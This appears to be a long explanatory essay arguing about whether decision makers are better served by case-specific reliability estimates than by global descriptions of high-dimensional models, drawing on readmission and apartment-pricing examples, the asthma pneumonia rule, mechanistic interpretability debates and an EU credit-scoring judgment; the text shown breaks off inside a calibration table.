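# Explaining a model's reliability case by case instead of describing the whole model

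## The question and the terms it needs

Doctors, loan officers and judges often consult a predictive model when they make decisions. Such a model is a formula or program that extracts regularities from past cases and applies them to a new one. The decision maker, the person who must act on the new case, may follow the model's prediction or reject it. Research on interpretable machine learning, which tries to make models understandable to people, offers two kinds of help with that choice. Some methods describe the whole model, for instance by listing how much weight it gives to each input. Others give information about the single case. According to one proposal, when a model has thousands of inputs or more, decision makers judge better if they learn why it is or is not reliable on the case before them than if they get a description of the whole model.

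Take a doctor who wants to know which of her patients will be back in hospital within a month of discharge. The hospital has given her a logistic regression with 2,000 inputs: diagnoses, laboratory values, drugs, earlier stays. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₀₀x₂₀₀₀)))

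Here the x's are the patient's values, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. If p is above one half, the model predicts readmission.

Suppose that the doctor sees 10,000 patients, 8,000 of a common type and 2,000 of a rare type (people with an unusual combination of chronic diseases, say). The model predicts correctly for 90% of the common patients and 65% of the rare ones, which makes 85% overall. The doctor's own judgement is right 75% of the time on both types. These are made-up figures, and they allow three simple ways of deciding:

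| Way of deciding | Correct, common type (8,000) | Correct, rare type (2,000) | Correct, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 (75%) |
| Always follow the model | 7,200 | 1,300 | 8,500 (85%) |
| Follow it for the common type only | 7,200 | 1,500 | 8,700 (87%) |

If the doctor knows only the overall figures, her best option is to follow the model every time. Once she knows that it gets 65% of the rare type right, she can use her own judgement for those cases, and 200 more patients get a correct forecast. The doctor and the model together then do better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. To do this, she needs to know where the model tends to fail, but not how it works.

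### Scope and object

Information about a model can differ in scope, covering either one case or the model's behaviour on all cases. It can also differ in object, covering either the reasons for an output or the likelihood that the output is correct. People often confuse these two distinctions, perhaps because the literature on explanation has developed the distinction of scope in much more detail.

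*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) describes global interpretability as knowing what patterns are present in general, and local interpretability as knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls an explanation local if it holds in the neighbourhood of one or more given inputs, and global if it holds over the whole space of valid inputs.

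*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) states these definitions formally. Write f for the model and x* for the case in question. A local explanation of f at x* is a simpler model T that stays close to f on every input within some distance r of x*. A global explanation stays close to f over the whole region where people intend to use f. In both definitions, T must have low complexity and low error, measured by how far it departs from f.

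Neither requirement involves the true outcome, so T can match f perfectly in the neighbourhood of a patient and explain f's prediction very well even when that prediction is wrong. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output, is therefore separate from the output's correctness.

Under these definitions, the doctor's weight list has no error, because the weights are the model, but its 2,000 entries make it too complex. It can also mislead her about a particular patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. For example, a large weight on dialysis adds nothing to the score of a patient who is not on dialysis.

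Crossing scope with object gives four kinds of information:

| | Reasons for the output | Likelihood that the output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole model** | Weight list: all 2,000 inputs with their weights | Overall error record: 85% correct over 10,000 patients |
| **One case** | Local explanation: three earlier stays and poor kidney values raised this patient's predicted risk | Case-specific reliability: this patient is of the rare type, on which the model is right 65% of the time |

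Reliability on an input means how likely the model's prediction is to be correct for cases like this one. A reliability estimate expresses that likelihood as a number, such as the 65%, or as a set. A reliability explanation gives the reason for the estimate. For example, the hospital's records may have held few patients with this combination of diseases, so the weights reflect the common type. The proposal asks for both the estimate and the explanation, presumably because a doctor who knows the reason can apply it to a patient who fits neither type neatly.

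Advice on who needs which explanation usually follows the rows of the table. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability for language-processing models, assigns local explanations to physicians and end users, and global ones to business decision-makers and scientists. That division by scope seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a physician should be told the reasons for a prediction or how likely it is to be correct.

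In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor compares this list with her medical knowledge and decides whether to trust the prediction. She uses the reasons to infer how likely the prediction is to be correct, and whether people can make that inference well is an empirical question.

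Jacob Steinhardt's *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) made an early distinction between "opaque" and "poorly understood" models, listing these as two of four engineering faults in machine learning. Models are opaque because many have hundreds of thousands of parameters, which makes it hard to see how they reached a prediction. Practitioners make do with looking up which inputs most influenced each wrong prediction, but he thought this was too laborious to last. By "poorly understood" he meant that it is hard to know when a model will work. He called the two faults related, though opacity concerns a system's present inner workings rather than predictions about its future behaviour.

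Steinhardt was thinking mainly of models that move to a new situation. Under a nearby heading, he cites a classifier that identifies names in text, whose accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on another that looked very similar. The doctor's rare patients are a milder problem because they come from the same hospital and the overall record already includes them. Steinhardt's list supports the distinction between the table's columns, but it doesn't address scope, so it gives no reason to prefer either row.

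Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*, an archived funding page for doctoral students, also lists reliability and interpretability as separate research topics, but it expresses the hope that interpretability will help people understand why they should or should not trust a model to perform well.

### Following one prediction and deploying a model

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. In the hospital, management decides once whether to introduce the model, and the doctor decides 10,000 times whether to follow it.

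The overall record bears directly on the management's decision, but it can be misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Their explanations of its predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A manager who saw this would rightly hesitate to deploy the classifier. Explanations of single predictions can therefore inform a decision about the whole model too.

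Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, links the two decisions. On one reading of trust, he writes, people may care "not only about how often a model is right but also for which examples". If a model errs only where people also err, handing control to it is not expected to make results worse. If it errs on cases that people get right, keeping a person in charge may always have an advantage. The doctor is ten percentage points better than the model on the rare type, so the hospital has a reason to introduce the model as an adviser and leave the final decision to her.

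The proposal concerns the doctor's decision about when to follow the model. An engineer who finds a fault by reading a list of the model's weights has not refuted the proposal. Even if doctors get better at deciding when to follow the model, that doesn't show that the hospital should have bought it.

### Reliance and over-reliance

The proposal makes a claim about people's behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses "reliance" only for what people observably do with a system's advice. Trust and reliance can differ. A doctor, for example, may have little trust in a model but still have to rely on it. Appropriate reliance usually means following the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct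 advice. The review found that researchers still measure these inconsistently.

The share of predictions that a person follows is the simplest measure, but a poor one. Suppose the doctor follows 85% of the model's 10,000 predictions and overrules the other 1,500. Every patient gets a correct forecast if those 1,500 are exactly the model's mistakes, but accuracy drops to 70% if the model was right about all of them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) derives the general form of this range and finds that it is widest when the share followed equals the model's own accuracy.

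Some researchers ask people for a first decision before showing them the model's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person switches from a correct first decision to follow wrong advice. When the first decision matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the model.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition confuses forming correct beliefs about how likely the model is to be right with choosing well given what one can observe. The readmission figures support this objection. Assume that, within each patient type, the doctor's errors are independent of the model's. The two then disagree about 2,400 patients of the common type, and the model is right about 1,800 of them. A doctor who knows only the patient's type can do no better than follow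 the model for all 2,400. Yet under the usual definition, she over-relies on the model in the 600 cases where her first judgement was correct.

Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the model's recommendation when it differs from her own. The appropriate level is the one a rational decision maker would have if she chose the recommendation with the better expected payoff in each case. A person over-relies if her level is higher than this and under-relies if it is lower. The doctor and the model disagree about 3,250 patients (2,400 common, 850 rare), so the appropriate level here is 2,400 out of 3,250, or about 74%.

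Hitting that level of reliance is not enough. If the doctor followed the model in a random 74% of the disagreements, she would get about 8,240 patients right, fewer than if she had never overruled it, because she would lack discrimination, the ability to tell the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. Guo and colleagues count the loss from poor discrimination separately from the loss from the wrong level of reliance. The usual definitions still work for counting errors, as long as they are used to judge a way of deciding over many patients and not to blame the doctor for each unlucky outcome.

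### The four premises

The proposal rests on four premises, and each can hold or fail without the others:

1. People cannot use global descriptions of high-dimensional models, that is, models with too many inputs or parameters for a person to hold in mind.
2. A model's reliability differs between inputs.
3. It is possible to estimate reliability on a single input and to explain it.
4. People who receive this information rely on the model more appropriately.

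The first premise has early theoretical support. Ribeiro and colleagues write that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to comprehend it, even if they can inspect every weight. Lipton considers a strict standard of transparency, under which a person must be able to step through the model's whole calculation in reasonable time. He argues that a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent by that standard than a compact neural network. Both arguments rest on judgements about the limits of human cognition, not on measurements of what people can do with a long list of features.

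The second premise matters in practice only if reliability varies enough to change what the decision maker should do. Suppose the model were right on 86.25% of the common patients and 80% of the rare ones. The overall figure would still be 85%, but the doctor, whose own accuracy is 75%, should follow the model for everyone, and knowing the patient's type wouldn't help her. Knowing how reliability varies helps her only if the model is less reliable than she is on some patients and she can tell which ones.

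The third premise makes two claims, one harder to establish than the other. Someone could calculate the 65% by comparing old predictions with outcomes, without knowing why the model does badly on these patients. Even this requires that somebody has noticed the rare type and recorded enough of its outcomes, and real patients' files don't come with the type marked. An estimate must also be calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the observed share of correct predictions.

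The fourth premise is about people, and it could be false even if the other three are true. A doctor who hears "65%" has to compare it with her own accuracy on such patients, which she may never have measured. She may also overlook the number, or follow the model anyway because the ward is busy. The proposal claims an advantage over global descriptions, so an experiment that compares case-specific information with no information can support only part of the proposal.

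## What weight lists and other global descriptions tell a decision maker

Premise 1 is that people cannot use global descriptions of high-dimensional models, such as the doctor's list of 2,000 weights. The list is harder to read than it looks, and not only because of its length.

### Reading a weight

In the doctor's logistic regression, the weighted sum is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability p divided by 1 − p:

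log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₀₀x₂₀₀₀

If one input rises by one unit and the others stay the same, the log-odds rise by that input's weight w, which multiplies the odds by exp(w). Suppose the weight on hospital stays in the past year is 0.3. One more stay then multiplies the odds of readmission by about 1.35. This takes a patient from 10% to 13%, from 50% to 57%, or from 95% to 96%. How much the same weight changes the probability depends on everything else in the patient's file.

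The size of a weight also depends on the unit. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed people this model of apartment prices in New York:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The weight on bathrooms is 350 times the weight on floor area. Yet in a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet, the floor area adds $925,000 to the price and the bathroom only $350,000. If floor area were measured in square metres, its weight would be about $10,800, but every prediction would stay the same. Analysts can remove this dependence on units by dividing each input by its typical spread before they fit the model.

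### Inputs that move together

Overlap between inputs is a harder problem. A weight gives the effect of changing one input while all others stay the same, but in hospital data inputs rarely change alone. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a model much like the doctor's, which predicts readmission within 30 days from 3,956 inputs. Four of these count a patient's inpatient stays: ever, in the last twelve months, in the last six and in the last three. One more stay this month raises all four. For a patient with 40 stays in total, the four counts together added about 1.11 to the log-odds, which triples the odds, but the largest of them added only 0.31. Anyone who looked up a single entry would badly underestimate how much earlier stays affect the prediction.

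In the extreme case, two inputs are always equal. Suppose the hospital records kidney failure both as a diagnosis and as a billing code, and each entry is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. Only the sum of the two weights then affects the prediction, because w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x.

| Weights (diagnosis, billing code) | Added to the log-odds if both are 1 | What a reader would conclude about the billing code | Added if only the diagnosis is 1 |
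|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | It is irrelevant | 3 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | It raises the risk | 0 |
| (10, −7) | 3 | It lowers the risk | 10 |

The three models make identical predictions for every patient on record, and more data in which the codes agree cannot show which weights are right. The choice depends on the fitting procedure. Penalising the sum of the squared weights would give (1.5, 1.5). Penalising the sum of their absolute values would rule out (10, −7) but leave the other two pairs tied.

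The table's last column shows that the weights carry some information that the past record lacks. If the hospital changes its billing system and the second code disappears, the three models will start to disagree. An engineer who sees the pair (10, −7) has reason to worry about such a change, however accurate the model has been so far.

Real inputs seldom match exactly, but partial overlap can still distort the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also built an eight-input version of their model, in which the weight on the total number of rooms was negative because rooms overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. In Lipton's example, the weight on flu vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

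A single weight also gives an input the same effect for everyone. In data on pneumonia deaths, Caruana and colleagues found that risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but that among those with cancer the youngest were at highest risk. No single weight for age can express both patterns. An analyst can add a term for the combination of age and cancer, but 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs, and 2,000 form almost two million.

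### One list for every patient

Even if the doctor understood the weights perfectly, she couldn't tell from them whether to follow the model for the patient in front of her, because the list is the same for the common type and the rare type.

Suppose a second hospital uses the same model, with the same 2,000 weights, but the model is right about 90% of the rare patients there instead of 65%, perhaps because those patients get better care at home. The doctor, who is right 75% of the time, should overrule the model on rare patients in her own hospital and follow it in the other one. She can't learn this from the weight list, which is the same in both hospitals. Finding the model's errors requires comparing its predictions with outcomes, and the list contains no outcomes.

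People can sometimes use their own knowledge to infer from a model's weights where it will fail, at least if they are specialists looking for a fault in a small model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this when they needed apartments that their model would misprice. They saw that the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the size of the home, so they invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model prices at $1,516,000. It is less obvious that a decision maker will make such inferences in the middle of her work.

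### Reproducing the calculation

Lipton's strict standard, which he calls simulatability, requires that a person be able to step through the model's whole calculation in reasonable time. He notes that this depends on both the size of the model and the work that one prediction takes. For example, a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can have thousands of branches even though each patient passes through only a few.

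The doctor may also need only a small part of the model for each patient, because most diagnoses and drugs on the list won't apply. Caruana and colleagues report that of the more than 4,000 terms in their readmission model, often fewer than 100 are relevant to any one patient. At ten seconds a term, going through 100 terms takes about 17 minutes, and 2,000 terms takes five and a half hours. Lipton concedes that a "reasonable" time is subjective, but even 17 minutes is too long for a ward round.

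A weaker standard, which Lipton calls decomposability, requires only that each input, weight and step make sense by itself. A list of 2,000 weights can meet it if the inputs have plain meanings. Nobody can hold the whole list in mind, but a doctor can look up the entry for asthma and judge whether its sign is plausible, though the caution about overlapping inputs still applies. Researchers still use the terms simulatability and decomposability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by both and keeps decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth.

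A doctor who works out the model's prediction from its weights gets a number that is already on her screen. The exercise can help her only through something she notices along the way, such as a relevant fact that the model leaves out.

### Experiments with visible weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether that happens. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight facts about each apartment, and participants either saw its weights or did not. Everyone saw the same facts and predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation of the model differed.

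In the first experiment, each person practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. The researchers measured how far the model's prediction was from the person's guess (simulation error) and from the person's estimate (deviation). The first ten test apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

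People who saw two weights were much better than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions. They also reported more confidence in the model than people who saw an eight-input model with hidden weights, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have helped, because people's own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's. The sample was large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how far people's estimates were from the model's, so a large effect is unlikely, though a small one could have gone undetected.

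On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who did not. The apartment with two bathrooms had actually sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1,190,000. Participants who had no model came closest to the true price. Seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people deviated from the model's price on this apartment, although the researchers also report that people who saw them made larger errors in estimating prices.

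| Experiment | People | What was new | Following the model on ordinary apartments: two visible weights against eight hidden ones | Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment: visible against hidden weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | No significant difference (p = 0.5) | Worse with visible weights (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | No significant difference (p = 0.63) | Worse with visible weights (p < 0.001) |
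| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they heard of the model | No significant difference (p = 0.38) | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments; two-input model only | Not compared | Without the warning, worse with visible weights (p < 0.001); with it, no significant difference (p = 0.996) |

(A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the presentation had no effect.)

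The third experiment also measured weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate toward the model's prediction when she revises, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who adopts the prediction scores 1, and someone who moves halfway to it scores 0.5. Showing people the model's weights made no significant difference to this measure either.

The researchers considered two reasons why visible weights made people worse at catching mistakes. The figures may distract people from the apartment itself, so that they overlook its odd layout. Or people who simulate the model well may get stuck on the high price they have just worked out. The second reason can't fully explain the harm, because visible weights still did harm in the fourth experiment, where participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction. The harm largely disappeared when a message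 in red told people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which fits the idea of distraction.

That message points to a reason why the prediction for a single case may be wrong, which makes it a simple reliability explanation, and it improved people's estimates. However, the researchers wrote it by hand for apartments on which they knew the model would fail, so it never raised a false alarm, whereas an automatic warning would raise some.

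The results support premise 1 only indirectly. In the first two experiments, people who saw eight weights did worst at simulating the model, following it and estimating prices, which suggests that even a short list can be too much. But the researchers noticed this pattern after the fact, and eight weights are far fewer than 2,000. A doctor who receives 2,000 weights may simply ignore them, and then they would neither help nor distract her.

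The results for the groups with two weights count against Premise 1, that the model's size is the problem. These participants reproduced the model's predictions well, so they could use the global description, but they still judged single predictions no better. The experiments suggest that describing how a model works may not help people judge single predictions, whatever the model's size. However, the participants were laypeople pricing apartments. A doctor might recognise a medically absurd weight, even though these participants saw nothing odd about the value the model gave a bathroom.

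### The asthma rule

The best-known case for global descriptions concerns a medically absurd weight. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana and colleagues recount that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.)

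Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients on record because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

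The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. They still rejected the network because they couldn't tell what other patterns like this it had learned. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find the negative weight and set it to zero or make it positive.

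Their worry about other faults turned out to be justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalised additive model on data from 14,199 of these patients. Such a model replaces each weighted input with a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A reader can inspect each curve as a graph, and logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The researchers also added terms for ten pairs of inputs, for a total of 56 terms. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease and says that the rule-learning program had missed both heart disease and chest pain. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here. The additive model's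 AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees.

This case is a serious problem for the proposal because the obvious case-specific information, an estimate of the model's reliability on similar past patients, would have misled the doctor. Suppose that 5% of the asthmatics on record died and that the model predicted 5%. Its predictions would match the outcomes perfectly, so the estimate would give the doctor reason to trust the model. She would then send asthmatics home, even though earlier ones had survived only because of intensive care and the model's predictions for them were reliable only as long as nobody acted on them.

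A local explanation could have exposed the fault by listing asthma among the reasons for a low predicted risk. But an asthmatic patient would have to come in first, asthma would have to rank high enough to be displayed, and a busy doctor would have to notice and question it. Someone who reads 56 graphs can find the fault before the model affects any patient.

Caruana also points out that the rule is appropriate for some uses. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep it, but a hospital deciding whom to admit must not. Only someone who knows both the pattern and the intended use can judge whether to keep the rule, and no accuracy figure for the model shows this.

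However, the story is a case study, and nobody counted the faults that readers of the graphs overlooked. It also concerns a model with only 46 inputs. When the same researchers turned to readmission, with 3,956 inputs, they explained the model's predictions for three patients instead of trying to examine the whole model. For each patient, they listed the six terms that added most to the risk. One patient's six terms were all drug entries that suggested aggressive chemotherapy. The researchers write that experts cannot feasibly examine every term carefully when there are many.

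So the paper that makes the best case for global descriptions accepts much of premise 1. It suggests sorting the terms in long lists by importance, since a few usually matter far more than the rest. The order depends on how importance is measured. A term for a rare disease may hardly affect overall accuracy and still decide the prediction for the few patients who have it. One measure the paper suggests, the largest contribution a term can make for any patient, would bring such a term to the top.

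### Models small enough to read

The proposal assumes that people will use a model they can't read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that for high-stakes decisions they should use a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one afterwards. Any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, and users can't tell whether it does so in their own case. Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as diagnoses and test results.

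The models she has in mind include linear models with few inputs, point systems that a doctor can memorise, and short rule lists. A made-up rule list for readmission might be: if the patient had more than three stays last year, predict readmission; otherwise, if the patient has kidney failure and lives alone, predict readmission; otherwise, predict no readmission. Anyone can apply this list without a computer, and it is both the model and its own global explanation.

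Where Rudin is right, premise 1 does not apply, because there is no high-dimensional model to describe. Whether Rudin is right depends on the problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models matched complex ones. In the readmission data of Caruana and colleagues, the additive model reached an AUC of 0.783 and logistic regression 0.752, but both could use thousands of inputs, and the comparison included no model with only ten.

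A small model still makes mistakes, and its user still has to recognise them. The two-input apartment model is about as readable as a model can be, but it overprices homes with more bathrooms than bedrooms because the number of bedrooms is not one of its inputs. A careful reader can see this quickly. Most of the evidence that people busy with individual cases rarely notice such flaws comes from this same model, so Rudin's argument is stronger as advice to the people who build and check models than as advice to the doctor.

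### Decisions that need a view of the whole

Managers who decide whether to introduce a model, regulators who audit it and engineers who look for systematic faults all ask general questions, such as whether the model ever treats asthma as a good sign or whether it uses race. A thousand explanations of single predictions can't rule these things out, because the next patient may be the exception. In an additive model without pair terms, one graph is enough to answer the question about asthma. Researchers can also combine many local explanations to describe the whole model, but the description then depends on which cases they choose.

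Despite their results, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that policy makers may demand transparency in the courts to ensure that judgements don't depend on race or its proxies. Proxies bring back the problem of overlapping inputs. If race and postcode always went together, a model with a weight of 0 on race and 3 on postcode would make the same predictions as one with those weights swapped, and an auditor who saw the zero next to race would wrongly clear the model. Caruana advises keeping such variables in the data during training, inspecting what the model has learned about them, and then editing it. With race among the inputs, more of its effect should fall on the race term, where an analyst can remove it, and less on the postcode.

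People who do this work have days or weeks and can study one term at a time, so decomposability is enough for them. The doctor has only minutes, but she can still benefit from what they find, because they can repair a fault or turn it into a warning about particular cases. An auditor who discovers the asthma rule could make the system display a note whenever the patient has asthma. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make the related suggestion that a second model detect unusual cases and alert the user. In such an arrangement, the global description contributes to the case-specific information instead of competing with it.

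### Neural networks

A single weight among the billions in a large neural network usually has no meaning by itself, so a list of weights also fails the test of decomposability. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try instead to work out which internal computations produce a network's behaviour.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that researchers can get what they want, which is a detailed description of a huge model that is also short enough for a person to grasp, ideally within short-term memory. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the compression would have to be about a billion to one. They add that nobody has shown that the network's reasoning follows steps a human could grasp. By their standard, the doctor's list of 2,000 weights is already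 too long, since it takes up eight kilobytes at four bytes per weight.

The field is divided over how much to expect from this research. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that Google DeepMind gave it a lower priority in March 2025. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more of it and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

A model's file size is a poor guide to how long its description must be. A network that has learned to add numbers may have millions of weights, but "it adds" still describes it well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a general version of this idea in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, and that there is a well-defined sense in which an explanation fits a network or doesn't. But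 a model that has learned many different things may need many such explanations.

A second objection is to the requirement that an explanation fit in a paragraph. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists. Theorists work as other scientists do, by running experiments, combining the data, and testing and refining hypotheses. Their conditions are unusually good because they know every weight, can repeat any experiment exactly and can alter any part of the network. An explanation too large to hold in short-term memory can still be useful to them, as physiology is to doctors.

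This reply seems right about the science, but the point about the doctor still holds, because she is a non-specialist and needs a short description. The science is also unfinished, by its researchers' own account. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by more than twenty researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, surveys what remains unsolved. For people who must act on a model's outputs today, premise 1 holds more firmly for large networks than for logistic regression. It remains open whether auditors and engineers will get a usable view of the whole model.

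### A formula as an explanation in law

European courts have faced a similar question about people affected by a model's output. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit insufficient. EU data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought this included the formula behind the score and the value the company had assigned to her for each factor. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court for guidance.

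The Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-203/22 in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is information about her own case rather than a description of the whole model.

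The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. In the Vienna court's view, the information the company gave the customer pointed to very good credit, although the real assessment was that she was not creditworthy. The Court also held that trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal. A company that invokes them must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

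The Court was interpreting a legal right, so its judgment is not evidence about how well people use explanations. The judgment also serves a different purpose from the proposal's, because the customer needs to understand the decision in order to contest it, while the operator, like the doctor, has to decide whether to rely on the score. A company could give the customer everything the Court requires without telling her or the operator how often scores like hers are wrong.

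## Reliability on one input and how it is estimated

A doctor can't learn from a list of weights how often the model is wrong about patients like the one in front of her. That error rate would help her only if it varies between patients (premise 2) and someone can estimate it for a single patient (the first half of premise 3). Both premises depend on what "patients like this one" means.

### Which cases count as similar

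Suppose a model predicts that a patient will return within a month. That single prediction will be either right or wrong. A reliability figure such as 65% comes from putting her in a group of patients and counting how often the model was right about them. But she belongs to many groups, and their figures can differ. Suppose the model is right about 65% of patients of a rare type and 88% of patients under 40, and she is both. A doctor who is right 75% of the time would do better to rely on their own judgment if the first figure applies, and on the model if the second does. Counting only patients who are in both groups could resolve the conflict, but there may be only three of them, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

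Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010), Stern traces it to John Venn, who pointed out in 1866 that every individual belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that it is a problem for people who treat probability as a degree of belief as well as for those who define it as a frequency.

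The problem is large in practice. Stern describes a study in which other researchers applied two models that predict death in intensive care to 11,320 patients. The models performed about equally well by the usual measures, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. Yet their predictions for individual patients differed by more than 20 points in 19.8% of cases and by 10 to 20 points in another 19.1%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with only three in common.

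A small example shows why this can happen. If three of six patients will die, there are nine ways for a method to sort the six into a high-risk half with two deaths and a low-risk half with one. All nine are equally accurate, but no patient is in the same half every time. Stern concludes that such models sort a population by risk but do not precisely identify any individual's risk.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) takes the more relaxed view that, because different methods are accurate on different sets of cases, people can choose one that is accurate on the sets they care about. Large disagreements between methods also help identify the worse one. The two intensive-care models were more than 20 points apart for about 2,240 patients. Among those to whom the first model gave the higher risk, the observed death rate can match at most one model's average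 prediction, so at least one model needs correcting for that group. This check needs many patients, so it can't be applied to a single one.

The doctor needs a group of past cases that is narrow enough to separate good predictions from bad ones and large enough to estimate a success rate. She doesn't need her patient's one true reliability, if there is such a thing. With 100 past outcomes, a success rate of 65% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, just small enough to distinguish it from her own 75%. With 20 outcomes, the margin is 21 points.

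### Calibration and discrimination

A reliability estimate is calibrated if, for every value s that it takes,

P(prediction is correct | stated reliability = s) = s

Of the predictions with a stated reliability of 90%, 90% should be correct. Medical researchers more often apply the same idea to the predicted risk itself. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* calls a risk model calibrated if a fraction r of the patients with a predicted risk of r have the outcome.

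Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In the readmission example, the model is correct for 85% of patients, so giving every patient a score of 85% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. The table compares this constant score with two others. Here the AUC is the chance that a random correct prediction has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| Score | Common type | Rare type | Calibrated? | AUC | Correct forecasts if the doctor follows the model whenever the score is above 75% |
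|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One figure for everyone | 85% | 85% | Yes | 0.50 | 8,500 |
| By type | 90% | 65% | Yes | 0.66 | 8,700 |
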